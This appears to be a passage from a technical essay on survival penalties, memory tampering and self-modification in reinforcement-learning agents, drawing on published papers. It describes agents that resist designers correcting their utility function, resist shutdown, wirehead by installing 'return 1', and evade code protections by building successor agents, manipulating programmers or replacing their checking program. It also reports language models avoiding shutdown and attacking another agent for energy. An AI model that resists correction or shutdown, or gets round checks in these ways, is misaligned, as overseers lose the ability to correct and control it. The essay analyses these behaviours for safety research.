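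Suppose the agent expects 100 units if it declines, 1,000 if it accepts a genuine offer and nothing if it accepts a false one. Without a memory clause, it accepts if it thinks the offer has more than a 10 per cent chance of being genuine. If it has a memory clause whose check rejects code that cannot act, accepting is worth 0 and the agent always declines. This protects it from fraud but also makes it turn down a genuine offer worth more under its ordinary utility function.

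The companion model by Ring and Orseau also lets the environment write to the agent's code. Their survival agent in effect has a memory clause with the strictest possible check, applied one cycle at a time. Both models keep the agent's processor outside the environment. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) also removes that separation, so the environment carries out the agent's computations. The sanity check is then a physical process that a fault or an intruder can interfere with.

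### Counterfeit memories

Even an agent with a perfect program will act badly if its memories are false. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, isolated this problem by assuming that the environment can rewrite the agent's memory but nothing can alter its code. In their first model, the agent is unaware that its memory can be rewritten, and it chooses the best action as if whatever history it finds there were true.

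A deterministic agent could detect some forgeries in its memory (Theorem 1). It can apply its policy to the stored observations and calculate what it would have done at each step. If the record shows a different action, the record is false. But this test only works if the agent's code has stayed the same. As Orseau and Ring point out, if the environment could change the code too, an earlier version of the agent might have chosen the different action. If a designer can protect only the agent's memory or its code, this is a reason to protect the code.

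Theorem 2 shows that the test can miss many changes to the agent's memory. Suppose the environment lets the agent act for 10 cycles, deletes the last 5 from memory, changes the final observation that remains, and then repeats the process. Every action in the record still matches the agent's policy, because the agent chose it after seeing the observations that come before it. After 1,000 cycles, the environment has altered the memory 100 times, but the agent can find nothing wrong with the 500 cycles it remembers.

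A reliable clock would reveal the missing cycles. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment could still deceive a reward maximiser with a clock any number of times. In some environments, such an agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable. The environment can then write an entire false past containing exactly the actions the agent would have taken. A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to predict, and they argue that an environment could fool it only a limited number of times. They acknowledge a gap in that argument, because they did not rule out a simple rule for turning a true history into a consistent false one. Encrypting the memory would, at best, help only in environments that let the agent write to its own memory.

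More computing power does not solve the problem either. Theorem 3 describes an environment that keeps returning the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its second action. A deterministic agent always acts the same way from the same memory state, so it never earns a reward. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses between them by coin toss earns half the maximum reward on average.

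A memory clause can give an agent good reasons to take precautions, such as keeping a sealed backup. It is much less useful once tampering may already have happened. A clause computed from the agent's own record would find nothing wrong with a good forgery. A clause attached to the agent's world model has a stranger effect. Suppose the agent remembers that box A contains 10 units and box B is empty, but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that someone planted this memory. If so, A is empty and B contains 20:

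| Choice | Without the clause | With the memory clause |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 6 |
| Box B | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0 |

The agent would open B if the clause were absent. The clause makes both boxes worth zero if the memory is false, so only the case in which it is true affects the choice, and the agent opens A. It acts as though its memories are genuine, however strongly it suspects a forgery. A fixed penalty for tampering would avoid this, because it would lower the value of both boxes by the same amount and leave B ahead.

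Orseau and Ring also considered an agent that knows its memory may be false, and so doesn't know which cycle it is in or what it has done before. To estimate how likely its present memory is, it has to consider every environment and every cycle that could have produced it. The estimate also depends on the agent's past actions, which depended on its earlier guesses about the past and future. Orseau and Ring stopped this regress by giving all past action sequences of the same length equal weight, but conceded that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

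### Three ways to value a changed future

An agent may also change itself on purpose. Everitt and colleagues modelled this by giving every action two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's next policy or its next utility function. The agent can make any change at any time and knows which change each action makes. They compared three ways of calculating the value of an action:

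$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & E\big[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & E\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & E\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $u_t$ is the current utility function, $u_{t+1}$ is the one the action installs, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose the next action. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later cycles, and $V$ is the value of the rest of the future, calculated in the same way.

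The hedonistic agent judges each stage of the future by the utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1". The new function gives every position the highest possible score, so always making this change is an optimal policy (Theorem 14). Afterwards the agent has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, and it may be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not mind being shut down, and the paper doesn't work out when each outcome occurs. By the earlier analysis of death as a missing percept, the agent would try to survive if it expected shutdown to end its stream of 1s.

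The ignorant agent keeps its current utility function but evaluates actions as if its current policy will make all its future choices. It therefore assigns the same value to two actions that affect the world in the same way, even if one of them also wrecks its code (Theorem 15). This is another form of the anvil problem. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense.

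The realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts which version of itself will be acting. It may still modify itself, but all its later versions act optimally by the original utility function (Theorem 16). If a successor would act worse after some percept, and every percept has a positive probability, installing it lowers expected utility, so an optimal agent doesn't do so. Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true of ignorant agents. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, regardless of how it breaks ties.

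The guarantee applies only to histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A successor may behave terribly in situations that should never arise, but damage could cause one. The model also excludes changes that others make to the agent.

### What the clause adds

The memory clause has a different effect on each of these agents. Imagine that the chess player has ten cycles left and expects to earn 0.6 in each if it keeps its utility function. If it installs "return 1", it will play so badly that it earns nothing by its original standard. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that the check rejects the change, the agents assign these values:

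| Agent | Keep the utility function | Install "return 1" without the clause | Install "return 1" with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The clause doesn't stop the hedonistic agent, because replacing the utility function with "return 1" deletes the clause too. A designer would have to put the penalty somewhere the agent can't edit. The clause helps most with the ignorant agent, which is the kind christopherj had in mind. This agent doesn't understand that the change will affect its play, but it can predict that the protected bits will change, just as it can predict that an anvil will break a computer.

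The realistic agent already rejects the change. Everitt and colleagues concluded that a utility function does not need to punish self-modification. They added that punishing it has a drawback, because some changes are useful and it may be hard to write a penalty that spares only those. Theorem 16 assumes that utility does not depend on modifications, so it does not strictly cover an agent with a memory clause.

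The clause can still matter to a realistic agent if the agent's utility function gives it a reason to remove code that its designers want it to keep. Everitt and colleagues mention two examples. An agent designed to learn its values by revising its utility function will want to modify itself to stop learning, because future revisions may work against its present values. An agent designed to explore may remove its exploration code, because exploring typically lowers expected utility. If the memory clause protected either piece of code, removing that code would be worth nothing to the agent.

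But the agent could obey the clause and still get its preferred code running by building a new agent elsewhere to run it. LessWrong's *convergent self modification* entry lists this method alongside indirect ways for an agent to change its own code, such as breaking into the platform it runs on, using a robot to operate a programming console or manipulating its programmers. A clause that names certain bits covers those indirect changes. It doesn't cover building a new agent, which leaves the original bits untouched, and the new agent does the work without exploring or revising its values. Omohundro expected the same workaround from a machine with a "revulsion" at changing its own code.

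A realistic agent also resists its designers if they want to correct a mistake in its utility function. The designers could write the check to accept any change they sign, and the clause would then impose no penalty for the correction. The agent would still resist, because a successor with different goals would score worse under its present utility function.

All this assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of a change. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) questions whether the argument that agents will preserve their goals still applies when the agent is part of its environment. An agent that can't calculate every consequence may approve a harmful change by mistake, and a good check could catch errors that the agent misses.

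### Whether the agent can improve itself

Quill_McGee objected that the penalised agent would not improve itself. Suppose its present design yields 10 units. An upgrade yields 20 if it passes the sanity check, but if it fails, the clause reduces the yield to 0. If the upgrade passes with probability $p$, its expected yield is $20p$, so the agent upgrades when $p$ is above one half.

More generally, an upgrade that multiplies utility by $g$ is worth installing when $p$ is above $1/g$. A tenfold improvement needs $p$ above 10 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement needs $p$ above about 99 per cent. As with the hardware clause, the result depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 100 to both yields before applying the clause raises the threshold in the first example from 50 to about 92 per cent.

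These thresholds assume that the agent has to install the upgrade before it learns the result of the check. christopherj's version puts the check first. If the agent can test a copy and install it only if it passes, a failure costs it no more than the price of the test, $c$. Trying the upgrade is then worth:

$$20p + 10(1-p) - c$$

This is more than 10 whenever $10p > c$. If testing an upgrade subtracts 0.1 units, the agent will test any upgrade with more than a 1 per cent chance of passing. So the clause needn't discourage self-improvement, and whether Quill_McGee's objection holds depends on which upgrades the check rejects.

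If the check requires the new bits to be identical to the old ones, Quill_McGee is right, and the agent can't fix even a known bug. A more permissive check might accept any program that does at least as well as the old one on 1,000 test problems. This allows improvement, but it also lets through faults that the problems don't reveal, and the clause imposes no penalty for them because the upgrades passed the check. If 1 per cent of the upgrades that pass have such a fault, the chance that 100 upgrades are all sound is about 37 per cent.

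The checking program also needs protection. Otherwise, the agent could replace it with one that accepts everything and then make any change without a penalty.

A better argument for Quill_McGee's conclusion has little to do with the clause. Bensinger counted a lack of self-improvement among the signs that AIXI is a Cartesian agent. The ignorant agent described by Everitt and colleagues shows why. It assumes that its present policy will make all its later choices, so it expects to earn 10 with or without the better program. Even a small loss of reward from testing the program would then deter it. It might still learn from experience that upgrades increase its reward, but it would have to try a few first.

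### Proof as a sanity check

A designer could also require a proof that an upgrade helps, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. According to *Gödel Machines*, the machine's initial code contains axioms that describe its hardware, its utility function and the code itself, and a program that searches for proofs. The machine works on its tasks with an ordinary problem solver during the search. It makes a particular rewrite as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful.

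Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. For example, if a rewrite would raise utility from 10 to 12 but the machine can prove that waiting for another one would yield 15, it waits. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The guarantee depends on the axioms, so if they describe the hardware wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful change.

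The Gödel machine's proof requirement applies only to rewrites the machine makes itself, so it gives no protection against changes caused by a cosmic ray or a technician, whereas a memory clause gives an agent a reason to prevent both. The requirement doesn't protect itself either, since *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) notes that an optimal rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher. If an agent with a literal memory clause made such a rewrite, later changes would have no check to pass, so it could never alter its protected bits again without losing everything.

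A proof of usefulness also doesn't show that the utility function measures the right thing. Ring and Orseau remark that the Gödel machine's design would not stop an agent from using the delusion box. If utility depends on the rewards the agent receives, the machine might well prove that faking them is useful.

The most obvious limit is that some good upgrades can't be proved useful. *Gödel Machines* restricts its claim about removing slowdowns to cases where the benefit is provable. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) answers that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. That seems too hasty, since engineers regularly adopt programs that did better in trials without proving that they will keep doing better, and many of these programs really are better.

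A further limit appears when the machine must judge a successor that also relies on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can prove it acceptable. If such an agent's reasoning about itself is too powerful, the reasoning becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes. If it is too weak, the agent can't approve obviously good ones.

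Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, helps to explain the dilemma. It shows that if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove the statement "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P would therefore prove every P, including false ones.

The agent might consider a successor that uses the same axioms but runs twice as fast, and that takes an action only after proving it safe. To approve the successor in advance, the agent would like to reason that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. That means trusting all proofs from its own axioms, which a consistent system cannot justify from within. If the agent adds that trust as a new axiom about its own enlarged system, it becomes inconsistent and can prove that a ruinous rewrite is useful. If it doesn't, it may have to reject a successor that differs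 only in speed. It can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. With a check of this kind in the memory clause, the agent could still make improvements whose effects it can verify directly, but Quill_McGee's objection would hold for many upgrades that involve trusting a successor's reasoning.

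## What trained agents do under failure penalties

Engineers routinely train learning agents with something close to a survival penalty. Most of these agents are simulated robots or video game players, and "death" means the robot falls over or the player loses a life. The episode then ends, the software resets the robot or player to the start, and the agent tries again.

Death in training differs from real hardware failure because only the agent's body is lost. Its neural network and stored experience carry over to the next attempt, so it can learn from thousands of deaths. A robot whose only computer burns out can't learn from the failure. Training experiments therefore show how a penalty changes behaviour when the agent has many failures to learn from. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would foresee a first failure from which it could not recover.

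Ending the episode already works as a penalty. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive, gives the usual update rule for Q-learning in a car that can crash. After each action, the learner moves its estimate of that action's value towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-c)\,\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. The indicator $c$ is 1 if the car has just crashed and 0 otherwise. With a reward of 1, an estimated future value of 50 and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the target is 50.5 if the car stays on the road and 1 if it crashes. Crashing therefore lowers the target by 49.5, even though the reward includes no crash penalty. Martin and colleagues found that AIXI likewise treats death as zero future reward.

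The software also has to distinguish a failure from an episode that ran out of time, or the learner would treat a timeout as a death. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the standard practice of cancelling future value only after a true ending. It also uses a milder form of termination that never resets the simulator. Each violation of a safety rule multiplies the weight of all later rewards by $e^{-\lambda v}$, where $v$ is the size of the violation and $\lambda$ sets the severity. With $\lambda = 1$, a violation of size 0.1 reduces that weight to about 90 per cent of its previous value. This resembles a hardware clause that cancels only future reward, except that each violation cancels only part of it.

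### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a designer also subtracts a fixed amount $K$ when the agent fails. We can calculate how large $K$ must be to make safety the best choice if we assume that the world is deterministic, every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and at least one policy avoids failure forever. We also assume that after a wrong move, the agent will fail within $H$ steps whatever it does, as when a car is going too fast to stop before a wall.

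An agent that stays safe receives at least $r_{\min}$ in every cycle, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. An agent that makes a wrong move can at best collect $r_{\max}$ for $H$ cycles and then pay the penalty:

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^H K$$

The safe choice is better whenever this is less than $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, which gives:

$$K > \frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H(1-\gamma)}$$

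If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $K$ has to exceed these values:

| Discount factor | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.1 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 10.6 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 18.7 | about 376,000 |

For a far-sighted agent, the required penalty is close to $H$, the most reward an agent could collect before it fails. A short-sighted agent needs a much larger penalty because it discounts future consequences more heavily.

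Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, proved the same condition in another form. In their model, failure leads to a death state with a reward of $-C$. They require:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

A reward of $-C$ at every step forever is worth $-C/(1-\gamma)$, so dividing the bound on $C$ by $1-\gamma$ gives the bound on $K$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and failure within 10 steps, $C$ need only exceed about 0.106. The designer has to list the failures in advance but doesn't need to know which earlier states make them inevitable.

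In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that a finite threshold exists under similar assumptions and that every larger penalty also works. Their threshold depends on the value of the best safe policy, whereas the bound above assumes only $r_{\min}$ per cycle. For example, a safe policy that earns 0.5 per cycle with a discount factor of 0.99 is worth 50, while an agent that will fail within 10 steps can collect at most about 9.6. The agent then has enough reason to stay safe without any penalty.

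They also calculated how the threshold depends on the task reward, using a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range:

- If the satellite earns 1 for resting at its target position and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough.
- If it earns 1 whenever it is near the right distance, however fast it is moving, the penalty has to be about 111, because the satellite can earn reward on its way to a crash.
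- If it loses 1 for moving fast and a little more for using its thruster, the penalty has to be about 136, because some safe routes now cost more than a quick failure.

A penalty also works better if it comes early. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot that loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time on a shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. With the shelf length, speed and discounting used in their plots, their formula gives a threshold penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 39 if it takes three. They therefore recommend penalising the earlier of two states that both lead to failure. For the hardware clause, this could mean penalising the loss of a cooling pump that nobody can replace in time, as well as the burnt-out computer.

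Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, an ant and a humanoid). They removed any reward bonus for staying upright so that the task would not already reward safety. Their agent learned a model of its own movements and used it to predict 10 steps ahead. The penalty was calculated from the lowest and highest rewards the agent had received so far. Over five runs per method, the agent earned at least as much reward as several existing safety methods, with far fewer failures. The same kind of planner without a penalty learned about as quickly but failed more often. When the researchers set larger penalties by hand, the agent failed less and its reward rose more slowly.

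The agent still failed during training, which the guarantee does not rule out because it applies only to an optimal policy in a correct model. Thomas and colleagues also proved a version for uncertain models, in which the agent assumes the worst next state its model allows. In practice, they averaged over several learned models instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore well.

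### When every policy carries some risk

These guarantees also assume that a risk-free policy exists. If every policy has some chance of failure, a penalty can only change which of them the agent prefers. Suppose a robot has three ways to work:

| Policy | Ordinary reward | Chance of failure | Best when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work fast | 11 | 5% | below 200 |
| Work carefully | 5 | 2% | between 200 and 5,000 |
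| Stand still | 0 | 1.9% | above 5,000 |

Every available policy carries a risk of at least 1.9 per cent, so no finite penalty can bring the risk below that. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the robot give up all its work to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

A more modest aim is a penalty that makes the agent choose the lowest risk available. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived such a penalty for tasks that end in either a safe goal or a failure, without discounting. In most cases its size is:

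$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min}) \times \frac{D}{\kappa}$$

$D$ is the largest number of steps that any policy is expected to take before the task ends. Controllability, $\kappa$, is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of ending safely, measured from the state where that difference is greatest. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, $D$ is 20 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the penalty is 44. If $\kappa$ is only 0.01, a difference of 1 percentage point, the penalty is 2,200, because only a hundredth of it counts when the two policies are compared.

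It is safer to treat this formula as giving a sufficient penalty than an exact threshold. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as exact, but in their own test on a chain of four states, a smaller penalty was enough at some levels of randomness. They also trained Q-learning agents to cross a small grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Across 70 runs of 10,000 episodes, small penalties led to more deaths in the lava and large ones to slower learning.

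In the appendix to their paper, Thomas and colleagues sketch another extension to random worlds, which aims to make every action with a risk below some level $p$ better than every action with a risk above it. The argument does not work as written. They assume that an action above the level leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, and their inequalities require $q\gamma^H$ to exceed $p$. But $q$ cannot exceed $p$, as they note, so if rewards are non-negative, no penalty satisfies the inequalities. For example, two actions with risks just above and just below $p$ have almost the same expected penalty, so no single penalty can always outweigh a difference in their rewards.

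A penalty is also unsuited to holding an agent to a small risk that the designer would accept. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, one action is safe and earns nothing, while another earns 1 and then leads to failure. The designer will accept the agent taking the second action 10 per cent of the time. The best policy is to take it every time if the penalty is below 10, and never if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all frequencies are equally good, including 100 per cent. An agent that should accept a limited risk therefore needs an explicit limit on that risk as well as a penalty.

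### Bonuses for staying alive and costs for every step

Engineers often reward survival directly. *HuMBLE* (2026), on training robots to walk, gives the robot a constant positive reward in every time step, both to discourage early endings and to keep the total reward positive. A bonus of $b$ per step is worth the following to an agent whose last step is $T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t b = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{T+1}\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

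A bonus of $b$ for each step survived has the same effect on the best policy as a one-off penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ in the step after death, because the returns differ only by a constant that is the same for every policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a death penalty of 100, so even a small bonus can act as a severe penalty. The bonus also penalises any other ending, including finishing the task.

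The reward on the step when an agent fails varies between standard simulated tasks. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), its cheetah loses 1 when it fails. The ant receives its usual health bonus of 1 even on the step when it fails, so only the loss of later rewards discourages it from falling. *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026) subtracts 20 when an agent's physical condition or social belonging falls to zero, then resets the agent. Whether 20 is a large penalty depends on the other rewards and the discount factor.

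When every step is penalized, dying early can become the best policy, as it does for AIμ under negative rewards. In the four-state chain of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, each step gives a reward of −1. When actions always work as intended, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy is to go straight there, for a total reward of −1 instead of −2. The agent heads for the goal only if the penalty exceeds 2.

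Early experiments showed how easily designers can add such incentives by accident. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the expert, and a formula turns this estimate into a reward. One common formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so it rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, while another, $\log D$, is never positive and so rewards ending it quickly.

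To measure the effect, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that always gave a probability of 0.5, so every move earned the same reward under the positive formula. An agent trained on the simulated hopper with this reward scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, without seeing any demonstrations. It did better than an agent that had copied the expert's recorded moves. The hopper's score includes a bonus for survival, so the agent could earn a good part of the score by learning not to fall. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that a reward for staying alive can teach a complicated skill with no other information about the task.

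The same incentive can prevent an agent from finishing its task. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a small example in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48 for those two moves, and almost nothing for moving back from 2 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77, but an agent that goes back once before finishing earns 1.06. In tests with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly, agents trained with the positive formula completely failed to imitate the human demonstrator, even with 600 demonstrations.

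A third formula allows both positive and negative rewards, but it too can favour early endings. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so most of its early rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that it often learned to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. They fixed this by learning the reward for the state after an ending from the demonstrations as well, rather than assuming it was 0. With this change, their agent learned the robot-arm tasks quickly.

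*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out a weakness in the remedy of learning a reward for ending an episode. If an episode can end in several ways, such as success or a crash, the learned reward may not distinguish between them. An agent could then learn that ending the episode is good without learning which ending the expert was aiming for.

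### Learners that forget disasters

A well-trained agent may fail so rarely that it loses what it learned about avoiding failure. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. These networks train on a store of recent experience. Once the agent stops dying, newer experience gradually replaces its records of death, and further training can change the network's estimates for dangerous states. The agent may then return to those states and die again.

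A larger penalty does not prevent this forgetting, because the learner forgets the penalty along with the rest of the record. An AIXI agent that survives in a risky environment also grows more confident, but for a different reason, since the Q-network has observed death many times and forgets what it learned.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simple game, *Adventure Seeker*. The player's position on a hill runs from 0 to 1, and each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, with some random drift. The reward equals the player's position, so it is highest next to the edge at 1, but the player dies by falling off either end. A good player goes right until it is near the top and then turns back. The Q-network soon learned to do this, but with more training it began to move right every turn and fell off. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a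 cart, the network never entirely stopped dropping the pole.

A method called "intrinsic fear" adds a second network that estimates the probability of disaster within the next few moves. This network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and it never discards the dangerous ones. The learner then subtracts a multiple of this probability from the value of each action. This acts as a survival penalty that starts before the agent dies and persists even when the agent hasn't died recently.

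In *Adventure Seeker*, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the warning had to cover the last 20 moves before a failure, because with only 5 moves left it was often too late to save the pole. A simpler remedy, replaying past disasters more often, brought no improvement. In all three Atari games, the agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than ordinary agents. They died less often in *Asteroids* but about as often in *Seaquest*, where Lipton and colleagues suggested that the agents may have found a way to trade lives for points.

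*Trial without Error* (2017) found similar forgetting in a different kind of learner that played *Pong*. A safety system blocked every catastrophic action, but the agent kept attempting them, and the rate fell only when the researchers stopped it from learning. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that avoids a survival penalty at one point in training therefore offers little guarantee of avoiding it later, unless training stops or something preserves the memory of failure.

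### Penalties that stop an agent from learning

Massiani and colleagues' theorem allows a penalty to be as large as the designer likes, because the best policy never incurs it. But a learner has to discover that policy, and may incur the penalty many times before it does. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested this with a small penalty. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid, and any step off the path sent them back to the start. In one version, each wrong step also carried a penalty of 1/128 of the reward for reaching the end.

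The penalty for stepping off the path doesn't change the best policy, because a perfect player never leaves the path, but it did affect learning. Six kinds of neural network succeeded in 6 to 20 per cent of attempts without the penalty. With it, all six had a success rate of zero over ten training runs each, because they learned to stay where they were. Adding a reward for visiting new places raised the success rate to between 13 and 59 per cent for the five networks that had a memory. The penalty was for wrong steps rather than death, but a learner that has to risk death to discover its task could face the same problem.

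*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes training a simulated lander with an emergency stop that ended the attempt if the lander came down too fast near the ground. Under one existing method, the lander received −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, so its only goal was to avoid stops. It learned to stay away from the ground altogether and never landed.

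Pronovost and colleagues explain that a penalty of this kind only rules policies out. If it rules out nearly everything except the desired behaviour, the learner does well. If many useless policies also avoid the penalty, nothing in the reward makes the learner choose a useful one. The team improved the results by keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that had some knowledge of the task. christopherj's agent has a better starting point than the lander because the hardware clause keeps the agent's ordinary utility, so staying safe and achieving nothing is worth little to it.

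### Agents with no coded survival term

An agent can also learn to keep itself running when nobody has rewarded survival. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the designer's only goal is for the agent to shut down. An agent that confuses what is useful with what is rewarding may treat each useful step towards shutdown as a reward. It then has a reason never to finish shutting down, like the imitator that went back to state 1.

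Designers can instead train agents to be indifferent to survival. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose agents moved around small grids and could press a button to make the game last longer. The reward encouraged agents to vary the game's length at random while performing well at whatever length resulted. The trained agents came close to the best possible result on both measures. Designers can apparently remove a preference for survival in such simple worlds, but it remains to be seen whether the method works outside them.

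Language models can avoid shutdown without any coded survival penalty, so their behaviour is a different kind of evidence. It may come from the model's training text, its assigned task or the wording of a prompt. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) produced shutdown avoidance through text alone, and a model argued most strongly against shutdown after training on answers that gave first-person reasons to keep running. Prompts can matter just as much. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for energy in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game.

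## Whether this is fear of death, and what understanding death would add

A rabbit that bolts from a fox may be terrified without any idea of death. Understanding death may also come without fear, as when a pathologist calmly examines a body. christopherj guessed that the penalised agent would be like the rabbit, acting as if it feared death without understanding it. To judge this guess, we need to know what fear is and what it takes to understand death, and researchers disagree about both.

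### Two meanings of "fear"

There is "no consensus in the scientific study of fear" (Adolphs, 2013, *The Biology of Fear*). Some researchers will not apply the word to animals because they think nobody can know whether animals feel afraid. Mobbs (2019), introducing a discussion among specialists in *Viewpoints*, traced the latest round of the dispute to the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who wants to change how scientists define and study fear.

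The older approach defines fear by its function, as a state that detects a threat and organises the animal's avoidance of it. Behaviourist psychologists used the word in roughly this way. According to *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"*, they meant a hypothetical variable that connects a stimulus with a response, and did not usually mean a feeling. In *Emotion, motivation and function*, Fanselow (2018) defines fear more broadly, but still by function, as the whole set of behavioural, physiological and experiential components of a system that evolved for defence against predators.

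LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, reserves the word "fear" for the conscious experience. He calls the machinery that detects threats and produces freezing or flight a "defensive survival circuit". His main evidence is that the two can occur separately in people. When experimenters showed volunteers threats too briefly for them to notice, the amygdala (a brain region involved in responses to danger) became active and the body reacted, but the volunteers reported no fear. Some patients with a damaged amygdala could still have emotional experiences. LeDoux concludes that information about a threat travels along one route to control behaviour and along another to help produce the feeling, so the feeling often accompanies flight without causing it.

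A review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence* points out that, under this definition, animals and infants can feel only arousal, not fear, because they have no word for fear. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* contrasts this with Fanselow's view that the activation of the defensive system is itself fear.

### What a survival penalty supplies

A survival penalty only scores outcomes, so it is not itself a state of the agent. The agent uses its model of the world to detect a threat, the penalty gives it a reason to avoid the threat, and it plans how to do so. Together, the model, penalty and planning do roughly what the functional definition of fear describes.

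The match is looser in detail. *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* describes a defensive state in animals as persistent, scalable, generalisable and negative. The effect of the hardware clause scales with the risk. If the agent expects 100 units of utility, a 1 per cent chance of failure lowers its expected utility by 1 unit and a 10 per cent chance lowers it by 10. The effect is also negative, in that the agent avoids what causes it, and it generalises to any hazard the agent expects to break the named computer.

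An animal may stay wary for some time after a predator has gone, even if it is now safe. But AIXI works out its best action afresh in every cycle, so once it judges the risk to be zero, the clause no longer affects its choices.

The clause's effect also doesn't depend on how close a danger is. A 1 per cent chance of failure reduces expected utility by the same proportion whether the failure would come today or next year, because the clause cancels the whole history. Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear* summarises Fanselow's proposal that fear and anxiety lie on a continuum according to how imminent the threat is. A designer could get something like this continuum by discounting the penalty.

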